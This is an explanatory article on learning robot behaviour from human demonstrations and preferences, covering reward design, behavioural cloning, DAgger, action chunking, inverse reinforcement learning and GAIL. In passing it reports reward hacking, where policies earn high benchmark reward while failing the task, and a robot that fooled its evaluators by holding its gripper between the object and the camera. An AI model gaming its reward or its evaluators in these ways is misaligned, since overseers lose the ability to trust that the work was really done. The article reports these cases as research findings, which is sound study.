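# Training reinforcement-learning agents from human demonstrations and pairwise preferences, and the limits of human feedback

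## Why train an agent from people's examples and choices instead of a written reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Researchers have used it to control simulated and real robots and to play Go and Atari games. Usually an engineer writes the reward beforehand, as a formula or a few lines of code. This is easy when the rules of the task already define success, as in a board game, but much harder for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) gives these two examples and was an early demonstration that people's judgements could replace a written reward when training large neural networks.

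Two families of methods let a person convey the goal without writing a reward. In imitation learning, the person performs the task and the agent learns to copy the recorded behaviour. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip each time. A program then works out a reward that would explain those choices.

### A robot that has to learn a backflip

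One of the field's standard test robots is a simulated one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. Three motorised hinges connect its torso, thigh, lower leg and foot. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the robot's documentation page in a widely used software library, the agent receives an observation of 11 values at each step: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six speeds. It then outputs an action, which here is three values, one for the torque on each hinge. The simulator advances 0.008 seconds and produces the next observation. A run from start to end is called an episode and by default lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time.

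The rule that turns an observation into an action is the policy. In current work it is usually a neural network, and learning consists of adjusting the network's internal numbers so that better actions become more likely. "Better" is a matter of reward. After every step the agent receives a number r for that step, and the sum of these numbers over many steps is the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the AI company's tutorial on the subject, gives a common version of the sum:

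R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over chance in both the world and the policy itself. The difference between reward and return matters for a backflip because crouching may bring no immediate reward and add to the return only through the jump that follows.

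Hopper comes with a reward for hopping forwards. The robot gets one point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode also ends as soon as the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Neither the reward nor the stopping rule is useful for teaching a backflip, in which the torso turns through 360 degrees. The stopping rule is in effect a second, hidden reward, because it gives the agent a reason not to fall over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* removed such rules from its experiments so that the agent would learn its task only from people.

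### Why the reward is hard to write

Somebody who wants a backflip must therefore write a new reward. The researchers behind OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) spent two hours on one and published the result, which amounts to this:

reward = spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × push + 0.05 × drift)

Spin is how fast the torso rotates backwards, height is the torso's height, push is the mechanical power of the three joints, and drift is how fast the robot travels backwards. The formula has no term for completing a turn or for landing. Landing well presumably helps only because a robot on its back cannot start another flip. The robot trained with this formula learned to flip, but less elegantly than one that OpenAI trained from about 900 human choices in under an hour. OpenAI describes the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Anyone can see whether the robot went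 over and came down on its foot. To write a reward, they have to express that impression in heights, angles and speeds, and decide how much weight to give each.

The right weights also change from one moment to the next. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots*, taught a four-legged robot to backflip by dividing the movement into five stages (stand, sit, jump, air and land), each with its own rewards and penalties. While the robot sits, it scores best if its torso is still and 20 centimetres off the ground. Once it jumps, it scores for height and backward rotation, and incurs a penalty if its rear feet leave the ground before its front feet. When the researchers combined all these terms in one weighted sum and trained the robot with a standard algorithm, it spent most of its time in the sitting stage and never jumped properly. They tried only one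 set of weights, so another set might have worked. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots*, did train a humanoid to backflip with a weighted sum. Their sum has 14 terms across five phases, with weights from 20 for the landing down to a quarter of a millionth for jerky joints, and a simulated force also supported the robot while it learned.

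Designers usually set such numbers by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked research teams how they had arrived at the rewards in their published work on self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had written a formula, trained on it, looked at the result, and adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the driving was satisfactory.

Language models can now do much of this work. Eureka, the best-known such system, has a model write a batch of candidate rewards as code, trains a policy on each, keeps the best and asks the model to revise it. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares several such systems, rewards produced this way typically far outperform those written by people. This greatly weakens the objection that writing rewards takes too much expert time, but the process still involves trial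 and error. In one Eureka run on a simple button-pressing task, the best of the eight first-round rewards led to success in 89% of attempts, while the worst led to no successes. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which covers 20 tasks for robot hands, 21.2% of Eureka's rewards gave no useful learning signal, and with another 10.4% the agent scored highly while failing the task.

The larger difficulty is telling which reward is best. Eureka chooses among rewards using a success score that comes with the benchmark, but a new task such as the backflip has no such score. Even when a score exists, it can mislead. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies for making a humanoid walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the researchers themselves, but the videos show robots flailing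 in a way few viewers would call walking. This is a mild case of reward hacking, behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer intended. Since a person still has to judge the behaviour, it makes sense to ask whether that judgement could itself serve as the training signal.

### What a person can supply instead

A demonstration is a recording of a person, the operator, doing the task, stored as observations paired with the actions the operator took. It shows what to do at every moment, not only whether the outcome was good. But the operator needs skill with the robot's body and controls. In the user study of *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants failed at least five times on average while producing ten successful demonstrations, and many complained about the joystick. Hopper, a one-legged robot, would be even harder to control,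 because the operator would have to set three torques 125 times a second. Another option is to record a gymnast with motion-capture equipment and reward the robot for matching the poses, but Kim and colleagues point out that each new task then needs an expensive round of data collection, and a one-legged robot has no obvious human counterpart to film.

Even a competent operator cannot attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen, steering it carefully around the hot stove but less consistently keeping the blade away from people. Many methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the operator behaved nearly optimally, so an agent trained this way may infer that distance from people does not matter much.

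Comparing two clips of an agent's behaviour requires less skill than demonstrating a task, because the person only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it. The method therefore suits robots that nobody can steer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors had a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds on the average pair of clips. The agent could keep practising while their answers came in. But each choice gives at most one bit of information, so training takes hundreds or thousands of them. The two clips must also be similar enough to compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that this becomes a problem when the starting conditions or the task vary from one episode to the next.

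Evaluative feedback is a signal of approval or disapproval, such as a button press, that a person gives while the agent acts. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learned from such signals. The trainer needs no skill at the task, only an opinion about what the agent has just done, but has to be there and paying attention. Kaufmann and colleagues give three reasons why people seldom replace the reward function entirely: scoring often enough takes a lot of effort, the agent would have to wait for any missing score, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. OpenAI's simulated robot needed about 70 hours of experience to learn the backflip, which at 0.008 seconds a step is more than 30 million steps. A trainer would need nearly two working weeks to watch all of it at natural speed, whereas the comparisons took less than an hour. For Atari games, where an agent may need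 thousands of hours of play, live training is not feasible unless a program learns to predict the trainer's scores and provides most of them.

Live feedback can also reach the agent during the behaviour, when there may still be time for the agent to change what it is doing.

Other forms of input combine these demands. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a person's improved version of an imperfect piece of the agent's behaviour. For example, the person might push a robot's arm to where it should have been. This takes some of the skill of a demonstration, but only where the agent went wrong.

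### Two names that overlap

"Preference-based reinforcement learning" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, refer to much the same work. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the older name, preference-based reinforcement learning, to two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who arrived at the idea independently in 2011. Both groups proposed inferring an agent's goal from qualitative judgements, such as "this behaviour is better than that one", instead of numerical rewards. "RLHF" came into use around 2021 and 2022, in work on language models, and at first meant the same thing. The researchers who ran the 2017 experiments on human preferences used the older name, but others now routinely cite those experiments as a founding work of RLHF.

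Since then, the meaning of "RLHF" has broadened. Kaufmann and colleagues take preference-based reinforcement learning to cover comparisons and rankings, and RLHF to cover those as well as ratings, approval of single behaviours, corrections, advice about actions and comments in plain language. They acknowledge that usage is muddled and that this is their own interpretation. A 2020 paper by Jeon and colleagues limited "preference-based reinforcement learning" to methods that adjust the policy directly from preferences, without learning a reward first, which would exclude the 2017 work.

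Researchers differ on whether demonstrations count as RLHF. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes them as a form of feedback in RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues leave imitation learning out of their survey because operators usually record demonstrations in advance, not in response to what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, uses the term more narrowly in practice, dealing mainly with language models trained on pairwise choices. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) merges the names "preference-based reinforcement learning" and "RLHF" into "preference-based RLHF". It is therefore safer to judge a paper by what the people in the experiment did than by its label.

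### Meaning, accuracy and timing

All of these methods rely on human judgement, which has its own limits. One is that a choice between two options does not record the reason for it. Merker and colleagues describe a robot that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Someone who prefers one path to another may care about the laptop, the person or the tilt of the cup.

The judgement may also be wrong. An OpenAI robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, and the evaluators mistook this for a grasp. Some outcomes are hard to see on video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark's score for table-top manipulation (0.78) but poorly for humanoids (0.26), where success can depend on how fast a robot with a strange gait moves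 forward.

Human feedback is also slow. A contractor needs three to five seconds for one comparison, and in that time a robot like Hopper running at natural speed goes through about 400 to 600 time steps. The delay hardly matters in a simulator, because the agent can continue with the reward it has learned so far and the worst outcome is a wasted episode. But a robot arm beside a person, or a car in traffic, can cause harm before anyone has judged its behavior.

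## How does an agent learn by copying an operator, and why do small errors grow?

The most direct way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to predict the operator's action from what the operator observed at that moment. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same technique that trains programs to label photographs, and it needs no reward and no practice by the agent. When the trained agent acts by itself, a small error puts it in a situation slightly different from any in the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger. This growth is called compounding error, and much of the research on imitation learning is about how bad it gets and how to prevent it.

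### From recordings to a policy

In a car, a computer can record the camera image and the steering angle many times a second. With a robot arm, the operator usually controls it remotely while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. Both recordings pair each observation o with the operator's action a.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple policy on a person's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart. One lap gave about 1,000 pairs of observation and action. The observation was the game image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and the action was the joystick position, a number from −1 to 1. The policy multiplied each of the image's 1,425 colour values by a weight, then added up the results and a constant.

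Training means choosing the weights, written θ, that make a loss as small as possible:

loss(θ) = average over all pairs of (π_θ(o) − a)²

Here π_θ(o) is the action the policy outputs for observation o. If the operator held the joystick at 0.2 and the policy outputs 0.3, the squared error is 0.01. Larger policies replace the weighted sum with a neural network, but the loss can stay the same. For a policy that outputs a probability for each possible action, researchers usually minimize the average of −log π_θ(a | o) instead, which is small when the policy gives a high probability to the action the operator took.

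At deployment, the policy controls the kart without the operator. It receives the current image and outputs an action, the kart moves, and the next image arrives. Each action therefore affects what the policy observes next. The training loss doesn't account for this, because it treats every pair of image and action as a separate example.

### ALVINN, a van that steered itself in 1989

The classic early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) gave the network a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one input for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 steering outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction with the highest output. In training, the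 target output was 1.00 for the correct direction and fell to 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for successive directions on either side.

The first ALVINN learned from artificial images rather than from a person's driving. Collecting real images of roads in all conditions would have been laborious, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew 1,200 road scenes. The correct answer for each scene was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network came within two units of the correct direction on about 90% of new artificial scenes. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through woods, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. Another group at the university had driven the same course twice as fast, using hand-designed image processing and a more powerful computer. However, that kind of software took many months to develop, while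 ALVINN trained in half an hour.

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a later version of the network learned to drive on paved, unpaved and multi-lane roads in under five minutes by watching a human driver.

Pomerleau had already warned in 1989 that a network trained only on accurate driving has no examples of how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake. The artificial scenes avoided this problem because the program could place the van anywhere on the road, including positions a careful driver rarely reaches.

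### How a 1% error rate can cost a whole episode

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage small copying errors can do. Suppose an episode has T steps, and each step is scored for harm from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Let e be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the operator's, averaged over the steps of the operator's own episodes. For example, T might be 100 and e might be 0.01.

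If every step has the same, independent chance of error, the chance of finishing the episode without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If an error did no harm beyond its own step, the agent would lose only T × e = 1 step on average. But if the agent never recovers from its first error, like a car that has left the road, it loses every later step too. A first error on step 1 then loses all 100 steps, and one on step 50 loses 51. On average, the agent loses about 37 of its 100 steps.

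The general bound needs only a few lines:

- Until its first error, the agent does exactly what the operator would do, at the same cost.
- The chance of an error somewhere in the episode is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is T × e.
- An episode with an error in it costs at most T.

Multiplying the last two gives the extra cost. If J stands for the expected total cost of an episode,

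J(policy) ≤ J(operator) + T²e

With the numbers above, the bound is 100 steps, the whole episode. It is so much higher than 37 because e is an average. A policy that errs only on the first step of every episode also has an error rate of 1 in 100, and it can lose all 100 steps, so no smaller bound holds for every task. Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the bound. For the 1,000-step episodes of Hopper, the one-legged robot from the previous section, the error rate would have to be one in a million to guarantee a loss of at most one step.

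This is a worst case, and errors do less harm in many tasks, but Ross and colleagues saw the same weakness in practice. Recording more laps of the kart did not make the copied policy fall off the track less often, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. They also copied a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the copied policy had no example of what to do right up against one and often got stuck there.

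### DAgger: the agent acts and the operator labels

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The algorithm lets the agent get into trouble during training and asks the operator what to do there:

1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. Choose any starting policy for the agent.
3. Repeat steps 4 to 8 for rounds i = 1 to N.
4. Set who acts in this round: at each step the operator does so with probability βᵢ, and the agent's current policy with probability 1 − βᵢ.
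5. Run one or more episodes of T steps this way.
6. For every state visited, record the action that the operator would take there.
7. Add these pairs to D and keep all the earlier ones.
8. Train a new policy on the whole of D, by behavioural cloning.
9. After the last round, return the policy that performs best in a validation test.

β₁ is usually 1, so the first round is an ordinary demonstration. Setting β to 0 in all later rounds often worked best. Step 6 distinguishes DAgger from plain cloning because it pairs the operator's actions with states the agent reached.

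Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(operator) + uTε + a constant

where ε is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states visited during training. The recovery constant u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. If the operator can always get back on course within a few steps, u is small and does not depend on the length of the episode. With u = 2, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 plus the constant, instead of 100. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger therefore helps a kart that has drifted towards the edge of the track, but it cannot do much for a robot that has dropped a glass.

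The guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to u × T, and the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Unlike e, ε covers episodes with the agent's mistakes as well as the operator's clean episodes, so it may be harder to keep low with a simple policy.

In the kart game, with one lap per round, the method's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. A policy trained with SMILe, an earlier method that gradually mixes many policies, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

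Labelling takes a lot of the operator's time. Fifteen laps contain about 15,000 images, and each needs a steering label. At the game's rate of five images per second, that is 50 minutes of steering, during which the operator's movements have no effect on where the kart goes. The operator also has to judge positions that a good driver would never get into. The method requires letting a half-trained policy drive, which is fine in a game but not on a road. The Mario test avoided the labelling work because its "operator" was a program, which labelled 5,000 states per round. In later methods, a person watches the agent and takes over when necessary instead of labelling everything.

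### Does plain copying always get this bad?

The quadratic bound uses only the policy's average error per step. Foster and colleagues obtained a better bound in 2024 by measuring error over whole episodes, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. One factor of T in the quadratic bound comes from the number of opportunities to err. But if the operator follows the same rule at every step, a longer recording also contains more examples of that rule. Foster and colleagues showed that, because of these extra examples, the chance that a policy trained with the −log loss departs from the operator anywhere in the episode need not grow with T. The extra cost is then at most linear in T, and does not grow at all if the total cost of an episode has a fixed ceiling. This roughly matches DAgger's guarantee without the labelling.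 The proof assumes that the learner's class of policies includes one that matches the operator, and that the class is simple enough to learn from the available data.

An analysis that counts mismatches also needs actions that a policy can match exactly, such as chess moves, words or button presses. If the operator turned a steering wheel to 0.2 and the policy turns it to 0.2001, the analysis treats this as an error. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner with n samples gets within about 1/n of the right value but still fails, with probability 1, to match it exactly. This makes e equal to 1, so neither the quadratic bound nor Foster and colleagues' improvement on it gives a useful guarantee for a robot arm.

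With continuous actions, errors can grow much faster than quadratically. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems that appear easy to control. After a push, the system settles down exponentially fast, both by itself and under the operator's control, and the operator's policy is smooth and deterministic. They proved that on some of these tasks, a learner can match the operator closely on the recordings but have an error in deployment that is larger by a factor proportional to 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200 steps.

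The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. Each system has its own operator, whose policy keeps that system steady but would destabilise the other. Whatever policy the learner chooses to copy the operator, its small errors will grow at every step in one of the two systems. Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle by themselves, but it would not copy the operator.

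The result holds for any learning method that has only the recordings, including methods that first infer a reward from them. It is limited to policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state, and have the same amount of randomness everywhere. It shows only that such tasks exist, and typical robot tasks may not be among them. For systems that are unstable by themselves, Simchowitz and colleagues proved the stronger result that, in the worst case, no policy of any kind can avoid exponential error growth if it learns only from the operator's recordings. They also found that plain behavioural cloning avoids the problem if the operator keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread out enough.

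### Carrying out several actions at a time

Many current robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before using the next observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why this can help an agent that makes errors. When the robot strays slightly, its observation changes, the flawed policy responds with a bad correction, and the robot strays further. During a chunk, the policy does not respond to the deviation, so the deviation shrinks if the system is stable by itself.

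Zhang and colleagues proved that for such systems, with long enough chunks, the error over a whole episode is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, and that this constant does not depend on the episode's length. The chunks can be short, because the length they need grows only with the logarithm of the numbers that describe the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity. The robot must carry out the whole chunk, because predicting ten actions and using only the first does not limit the error. In a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool, slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate of policies trained on 100 demonstrations.

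Some robots easily meet the stability condition. If the policy outputs a target position for a robot's hand, a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards that target, and small disturbances die out. Hopper doesn't meet the condition, because its actions are raw torques and it falls over unless something keeps balancing it. Chunking also has a practical limit, because a robot can't react to unexpected events in the middle of a chunk.

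For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add a small random disturbance to each of the operator's commands before the robot carries it out, but record the command as the operator gave it. The recordings then show the operator correcting many small deviations, which is the kind of example Pomerleau wanted in 1989. They leave some episodes undisturbed because the disturbed ones drift away from what the operator would normally do. Training on both kinds of episode keeps errors from growing exponentially, provided that the system and the operator's policy are smooth and the operator can keep the system stable.

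Unlike DAgger, the method needs only one round of recording. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it did about as well with enough noise as more elaborate methods that collect data repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than DAgger, which can suffer when the agent's own attempts go badly. With a real robot, however, the operator and anyone nearby would have to cope with the jolts the noise causes.

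### When the average of two good actions is a bad one

Compounding error is not the only weakness of copying. Suppose half of the demonstrations steer round a tree on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A policy that outputs x and learns with the squared loss incurs an average loss of

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

This is lowest at x = 0, which steers straight into the tree. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robot arms. An arm can often reach the same point with different sets of joint angles, and the average of two such sets may put the hand somewhere else.

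The solution is a policy that can represent several separate actions for the same observation. ALVINN's 45 outputs allowed this in principle, since left and right turns could each have a peak and the van would follow the higher one. Current methods mostly take one of two forms. In the first, the policy's action depends on a hidden code as well as the observation. During training, another network computes the code from the operator's action, and at deployment the program draws a code at random. The code must carry at least one bit to distinguish two equally common ways round the tree. But training usually also penalises codes that carry information about the action, so that randomly drawn codes will work at deployment. Datres and colleagues proved that if this penalty is too strong, the policy can no longer distinguish the demonstrated options.

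The alternative is a diffusion or flow model, which turns random noise into an action over several small steps. Some noise samples lead to a left turn and others to a right turn. A very smooth transformation cannot easily separate the two groups, so it either drops some options or produces some actions that lie between them.

Chunks also help here, because a policy that commits to a chunk stays on one side for a while. If it chose again at every moment, it could keep switching between left and right.

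The evidence does not support the common explanation that diffusion policies do well in robotics because they can represent several valid actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with plain regression on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Regression did about as well on most tasks and fell behind by more than 5% on only a handful, which demanded high precision. The flow policies were also not using several options. In Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the researchers placed the robot where going left and going right were equally good, and all the sampled actions went to one side. Averaging 64 sampled actions should greatly reduce success if they point in different directions, but success fell only from 97% to 95%, and from 80% to 76% on the tool-hanging task.

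Pan and colleagues also removed the ambiguity from the tool-hanging data by recording new demonstrations from a policy that always took the same action in the same situation. The flow policy still succeeded more often than regression, at 72% against 64%. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to computing the action in several steps, with noise added during training and a training target for each step. A simplified policy with only two steps performed about as well as the full flow models. Simchowitz and colleagues found a similar advantage when they simulated one of their treacherous tasks, in which the operator had only one way of acting. A diffusion policy strayed less than plain regression, and less still with chunks of 4 or 8 actions, although sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy.

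Restoring the lost options does not seem to raise success either. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) presents a training method that assigns noise to the demonstrated actions differently. On Push-T, the share of attempts that took the less common route rose from 2.4% to 35%, while the success rate stayed about the same. On two tasks with four demonstrated options each, the new policy kept all four, but success fell from 100% to 93% for placing a shoe and from 87% to 73% for rotating a QR code. These percentages are consistent with as few as 15 attempts each, in which case the new policy had one fewer success on the first task and two fewer on the second.

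Datres and colleagues likewise found little ambiguity in the standard simulated benchmarks. They did find the predicted failures in navigation tasks they built to have several solutions, and on a physical robot that could do its task in two ways. So averaging is a problem when the demonstrations contain distinct strategies, but the benchmarks rarely test for it. Keeping several strategies would matter most when something blocks the usual one.

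### How far copying has come on real robots

The largest current systems learn from far more data than any of these experiments. In April 2026, the startup Generalist AI released GEN-1, a general model for controlling robots, trained from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data, according to The Robot Report. Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026) reports that the model needs roughly one more hour of robot data for a new task. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it succeeds more than 99% of the time on several tasks and works almost three times as fast as earlier models.

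By the arithmetic above, a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without an error requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. Either GEN-1 errs that rarely or, more plausibly, it recovers from many of its errors. Elite Robots (2026), which made the arms Generalist used, counted more than 1,800 block stackings and 200 box foldings without human intervention. At a success rate of exactly 99%, about 18 of 1,800 stackings would fail, so on this task the robot must be considerably more reliable than that or able to try again after a fumble. Generalist says some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

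GEN-1's training also included reinforcement learning, so it is not a pure case of copying. Its successor, GEN-1.5, which Generalist released in August 2026, comes closer to testing what one demonstration can convey. A person performs the task once, for example with handheld grippers, and the model attempts it without further training. IoT Tech News reported that the model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks.

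## Can the operator's goal be recovered from demonstrations?

A cloned policy copies the operator's actions without modeling the operator's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer that goal from the demonstrations. A program searches for a reward under which the demonstrations earn a high return, then trains an agent on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. If the inferred reward is right, the agent can learn what to do in situations the demonstrations don't cover, and may even do the task better than the operator.

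Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), part of their motivation was that a reward is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. "Reach the charger and stay dry" fits on one line, while a policy needs an action for every position. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a reward can also be useful to a somewhat different agent, such as one that meets situations the demonstrator never faced.

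### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Consider a robot on a grid of six squares:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D (start) | E (puddle) | F (charger) |

The robot can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. Its operator always steers it from D to F the long way, through A, B and C. Suppose the reward is 10 for reaching F, which ends the episode, and −p for stepping on E. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are

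through the puddle: −p + 0.9 × 10 = 9 − p

round the top: 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29

The detour is better whenever p is more than 1.71, so a penalty of 2 explains the recordings as well as a penalty of 200. A reward with no penalty but a bonus of 0.7 for each step on A, B or C also explains them, because the detour then earns about 9.19 and the direct route 9.

All three rewards fit everything the operator did, but they lead to different behavior if a box blocks B and the only way to the charger is through E. With a penalty of 2, the robot should cross the puddle. With a penalty of 200, it should stay where it is and let its battery run down. With the bonus, it should cross as if the floor were dry.

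A reward of zero everywhere fits too, because every route then has the same return and every policy is optimal. Any other constant has the same effect if the length of the episode does not depend on the agent. (If it does, as under Hopper's stopping rule, a constant positive reward favours staying upright.)

Different rewards for individual moves can also produce the same best route. If we give each square a number Φ, with Φ = 0 at the charger, and add 0.9 × Φ(new square) − Φ(old square) to the reward for each move, the discounted additions over a whole route cancel except for −Φ(D). This term is the same for every route, so the best route doesn't change. For example, setting Φ to 2.22 on E and 0 elsewhere replaces a penalty of 2 for entering the puddle with a penalty of 2.22 for leaving it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour alone can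 never determine Φ, even if the learner knows how the world works and the demonstrator follows a known model of noisy choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the rewards of actions the demonstrator never takes also remain undetermined.

These changes are harmless as long as actions keep having the same effects. But if a program stores the altered reward as one number for each pair of situation and action, and the actions later lead to different situations, the added amounts may no longer cancel.

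Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies. This heuristic excludes the zero reward, but it works badly with imperfect operators. If a driver sometimes takes a poor route, there may be no reward that makes the driver's behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative.

### Treating better routes as more probable

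Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the operator is always optimal. In their model, the probability of a route is

P(route) = e^(θ · f(route)) / Z

Here f(route) is a list of the route's features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ is a list of their weights. The route's total reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route e (about 2.7) times as likely. Of all the distributions that match the operator's average features, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it adds no further preferences.

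A program fits the weights by comparing the average features of the operator's demonstrations with the averages the model predicts. If the model predicts three left turns per trip and drivers make two, the program lowers the weight on left turns. It keeps adjusting the weights until the averages agree.

On the grid, suppose the operator takes the detour on 9 trips out of 10 and crosses the puddle on the other. If these are the only two routes, the detour's total reward must be higher than the puddle route's by ln 9, or about 2.2. With 99 detours in 100 trips, the difference would be 4.6. The zero reward no longer fits, because it would make the two routes equally common. The operator's lapses are informative because, without them, the estimated difference would grow without limit unless the program also penalised large weights.

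Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments, but the reward used only 22 features. The model was then given the start and end of 7,403 trips held out for testing. On average, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for predicting the fastest route and 75% for an earlier method based on margins. A method that modelled each turn separately reached almost 78%, so most of the gain came from learning a reward rather than from this particular formula.

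Unlike plain cloning, the method uses one set of weights for every destination. A cloned policy would have to learn from examples which way to turn at each junction for each destination, whereas a route planner using the inferred reward can find a route to an address no taxi visited. However, the method needs the map and well-chosen features. The original version also handled chance events only approximately. A refinement called maximum causal entropy handles them properly, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

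### Two networks, one trying to tell the agent from the operator

Many of these methods are expensive because every adjustment of the reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem again. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked whether the reward is necessary if the aim is only to imitate. They proved that inferring a reward without any restriction on its form, and then training on it, yields a policy that visits the same situations and takes the same actions as the operator, equally often. Their algorithm aims for that match directly. It trains a policy alongside a second network, the discriminator, which receives an observation and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the agent:

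1. Let the current policy act, and record its observations and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises on the agent's pairs and falls on the operator's.
3. Adjust the policy by a step of reinforcement learning, with −log D as the reward, so that it earns more where it resembles the operator.
4. Repeat.

Formally, the policy minimises and the discriminator maximises

average of log D over the agent's pairs + average of log(1 − D) over the operator's pairs

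with an optional bonus for randomness in the policy.

Unlike a cloned policy, an agent trained this way loses reward when it drifts into situations the operator never met, because the discriminator can then easily distinguish it from the operator. It therefore learns to avoid drifting or to recover, which counters compounding error without further help from the operator. The discouraging proofs about continuous actions in the previous section do not apply, because they concern learners that have only the recordings, and this agent also practises.

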